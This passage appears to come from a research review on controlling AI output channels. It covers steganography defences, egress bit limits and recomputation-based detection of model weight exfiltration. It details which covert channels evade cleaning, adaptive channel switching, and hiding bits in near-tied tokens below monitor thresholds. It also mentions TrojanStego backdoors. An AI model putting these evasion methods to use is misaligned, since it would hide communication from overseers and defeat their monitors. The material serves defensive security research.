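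Limiting a model to a short list of permitted answers does not make its answer honest. A false "yes" to the question of whether a new drug is safe could do great harm. The answer can also signal an accomplice, and by Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic confinement, a single bit may be enough. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry a thousand bits, so the owner has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the list.

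A small, trusted program can enforce such a list and add noise to the answers. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) proposes this for a model that runs in a web browser and sorts users into professional groups for advertisers. Nobody has to trust the model. The program around it accepts only labels from a fixed scheme, releases them at most once a week to each website, and sometimes replaces a label with a random one. If a label has *C* possible values and the program keeps the model's choice with probability *p*, the label carries at most

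$$\log_2 C - H(p, q, \ldots, q), \qquad q = \frac{1-p}{C-1},$$

where *H* is the entropy of the program's random choice and *q* the probability of each other value. With four values and *p* = 0.7, the limit falls from 2 bits to 0.64. For the four kinds of label in the proposal, the limits add up to about 5.3 bits per website per week. A description that singles out one browser takes about 18 bits, so the model would need more than three weeks to leak it through a single site. This is a proof about anyone who watches the advertising bids, and it holds however malicious the model is. It also still allows the model to leak one carefully chosen bit every week, and the noise makes the labels less useful to honest advertisers.

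Limiting how much data can leave works best when a thief needs a lot of it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reasons that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of model weight data. The limit must also leave room for the output that ordinary users need, but text compresses far better than weights, so an operator that compresses answers can set a stricter limit. The paper suggests the strictest limits for the most capable models. Such a model would only answer questions from a weaker model, under a cap on the number of bits, and the weaker model would write all the text that users see. This design is similar to Armstrong's oracle, except that a machine asks the questions.

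Because thieves can compress a model's weights, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers making weights harder to compress, as well as limiting transfers inside the data centre. If the servers that hold the weights are physically separate from those that assemble the final output, the connection between them needs only enough capacity for the model's text. A thief with access to the servers that hold the weights could then not use the much larger capacity that images and other media require.

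### Padding, delay and cleaning

Padding and delay change the size or timing of the model's answer without changing its text. Padding can be completely effective, as in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it adds a great deal of traffic. An operator can combine these measures with changes to the text of an agent's messages. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a program that inspects and alters everything an agent sends out.

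The program removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts the fields of structured data in a standard order. It also standardises spacing, synonyms, contractions and the use of active and passive voice. Each recipient has an allowance for suspicious content, which refills at a fixed rate. For example, a block of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write arbitrary data as text, can carry up to 6*n* bits. When the allowance runs out, the program delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

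Metere built working encoders for each channel and measured the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered, in 20 trials per setting. With only the harmless cleaning steps active, the program blocked messages hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order. Messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 arrived in full, although the program flagged every one. With all the steps active, no information got through on any channel.

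In the timing tests, rounding the sending times to a coarse grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a fixed rate closed the channel, because the gaps between messages no longer depended on the sender. Adding a random delay to each message has less overhead but only reduces the capacity.

Some image channels are hard to remove. A sender can encode data in a picture's overall brightness, and giving every picture the same brightness would ruin many of them. The program instead rounds the brightness to eight levels, which still lets a sender pass up to three bits per picture.

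Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, designed both the encoders and the defence, so the zeros apply only to those encoders. A sender could still encode information in its choice of which facts to mention. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The program's most thorough step uses another model to reword the whole message, but the program skips this step if that model is unavailable.

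### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Rewriting changes legitimate messages as well as hidden ones, so an operator may prefer to rewrite only messages that a detector flags. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested how much less protection this gives than rewriting every message.

The researchers used two open models of 7 billion parameters to generate 160 innocent responses on conversational and technical topics, then made versions with hidden messages. One method hid about one bit per token in the model's choice among likely tokens. Another hid one to four bits in the choice of synonyms, and a third hid eight bits in invisible characters. The researchers kept only versions from which a receiver could recover the whole message before any defence was applied. All three methods worked for 104 of the innocent responses, and the main comparison uses these.

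The detector combined 17 measurements, mostly of the probability that two other language models assigned to the text. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. The defence removed these characters and used a small model to paraphrase the other texts. Dimgba and Williams compared applying the defence to every response with applying it only to responses that the detector flagged. They tested the detector at a sensitive setting and at a strict one meant to limit false alarms to 1 per cent.

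| Out of 104 responses of each kind | Treat everything | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in token choice stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages in synonyms stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Messages in invisible characters stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Innocent responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriting was equally good in all three columns, but the strict detector made it almost useless against synonyms. The detector flagged only one of 104 texts with a hidden message, and one of 104 without. Its overall score had looked respectable because, given one text of each kind, it ranked the one with the message as more suspicious about 90 per cent of the time. That average hid a large difference between token choice, at 99 per cent, and synonyms, at 73 per cent. An operator would gain nothing by improving the rewriting, since the messages that got through were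 never rewritten.

A sender who knows this can switch to the channel that the detector is least able to detect. Dimgba and Williams used the sensitive detector to simulate this with 48 responses over four rounds. Senders that never changed their method delivered a total of about 10 bits per round. Senders that switched between token choice and synonyms after each failure delivered 19 or 20 bits per round from the second round onwards, all through synonyms. The gain came from only six or seven of the 48 responses and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomly varying the rewriting gave no clear advantage over rewriting each text in a fixed way.

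The effect on honest users is less certain. In the repeated test, the defence rewrote 16 of the 48 innocent responses. Their similarity to the originals, scored automatically on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.96, with a low of 0.90. The same model did the rewriting and the scoring, and no human checked whether facts, instructions or computer code had survived. A medical answer could score high even if the rewriting had changed a dose.

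In this study, "stopped" means that the receiver did not recover the whole message. Part of a message could still leak, although when the receiver recovered some bits from reworded token-choice messages, only about half were correct, as expected from guessing. The senders also had to choose from a fixed list of methods. In earlier experiments, Dineen and colleagues' agents learned to communicate despite constant rewording, and Zhou and May's messages often survived in the pattern of reasoning steps. Rewriting everything is much safer than waiting for a detector to flag a message, but it has worked best against codes that senders fixed in advance.

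### Recomputing a model's output

An operator can audit a server by repeating some of its work on a trusted machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* develops this check for the case where an attacker controls the server and hides stolen weights in the choice of tokens.

The check relies on the seed, the starting number that determines a server's random choices. In one common method, the software uses it to calculate a random bonus for every token, then picks the token with the highest total:

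$$Y^* = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right),$$

where *z* is the model's score, *T* the temperature and *g* the bonus. Suppose *T* is 1, two tokens have scores of 3.0 and 2.5, and the seed gives them bonuses of 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the server must send the second token. If it sent the first, the trusted machine will notice when it repeats the calculation with the same seed.

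Checking responses takes less computing time than generating them because the trusted machine already has the finished text and can process all its tokens in one pass. This uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing the tokens one by one. The machine also needs to check only a random sample of responses, as long as the attacker cannot predict which ones it will choose.

Numerical noise limits the check. If two tokens had totals of 3.20000 and 3.20001, a difference in rounding could reverse their order on an honest server. The checker must therefore accept either token, and an attacker can choose between them to send one bit. In these tests, about 2 per cent of tokens were ambiguous in this way. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether harmless noise alone can explain the differences.

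If the checker accepts any of *A* tokens at a position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ *A* bits there. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, these limits added up to less than 0.5 per cent of the information an attacker could otherwise have sent. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. It assumes that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing, and that nobody can tamper with the trusted machine or the records.

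The remaining rate still matters on a large enough system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts it at roughly 0.1 bits per token and considers 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}.$$

At that rate, one terabyte would leave in under three days. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every output.

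### Telling an attack from rounding errors

In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often harmless traffic from four open models differed from the rerun. Only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, but because a response contains many tokens, between 41 and 87 per cent of responses had at least one difference. An operator who raised the alarm at every mismatch would constantly raise false alarms.

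Their monitor also accounts for how close the decision was. Harmless mismatches occurred in roughly 10 to 40 per cent of cases when the two best totals were nearly equal, but in fewer than one in 1,000 when the gap was wide. The monitor estimates these rates from trusted traffic, then adds up evidence over many responses using the same kind of running total that Rose and colleagues proposed for detecting collusion. As long as the traffic and the software stay the same, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

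An attacker who did not know the seed could not tell which decisions were close, and the monitor caught such attacks on all four models after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could limit deviations to places where the totals were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every such attack that carried 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where harmless mismatches were common even at wide gaps, the monitor caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token.

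At that undetected rate, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take about 4,200 tokens, or about 15 responses of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may make stealing a whole model too slow to be worthwhile but do not protect small secrets.

### Removing the noise

A checker that reproduced the server's rounding exactly could reject every mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this is usually possible on Nvidia GPUs without slowing the server. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the type of GPU, the software, the model's format, the division of work between chips and the batch size were the same. Most of these stay fixed while a server runs, so the server only needs to record the batch size at each step, plus some details of the batch if the batch mixes prompts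 with answers in progress. Changing the content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result.

The exceptions were a few programs that unpack weights stored at low precision. These programs let parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Another version of the same software avoided the problem.

The auditor does not even need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. When it calculated one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU. This is slow, but sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share *p* of the server's records is false, checking *k* of them at random finds at least one with probability

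$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. For a service that handles two trillion tokens a day, Cankaya estimates that checking a sample of this size would take about three server processors, or at least 30 once the computation needed to imitate the chips is included. The imitation does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of most such models on GPUs also matched exactly.

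Exact rounding can also reveal work that the server's owner has not declared. If the owner secretly adds requests to a batch, the change in batch size may alter the last digits of the declared answers. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence, so an inspector looking for hidden work may prefer that the owner not install them, even though the owner has reason to use them to keep users from influencing one another.

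Rerunning a model on a trusted machine can show whether the server ran it faithfully, and so can catch someone who tampers with its output. But even a perfect rerun cannot detect a message that the model's own weights lead it to hide, as in TrojanStego, because the trusted machine will choose the same words and the check will pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes the case of a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.
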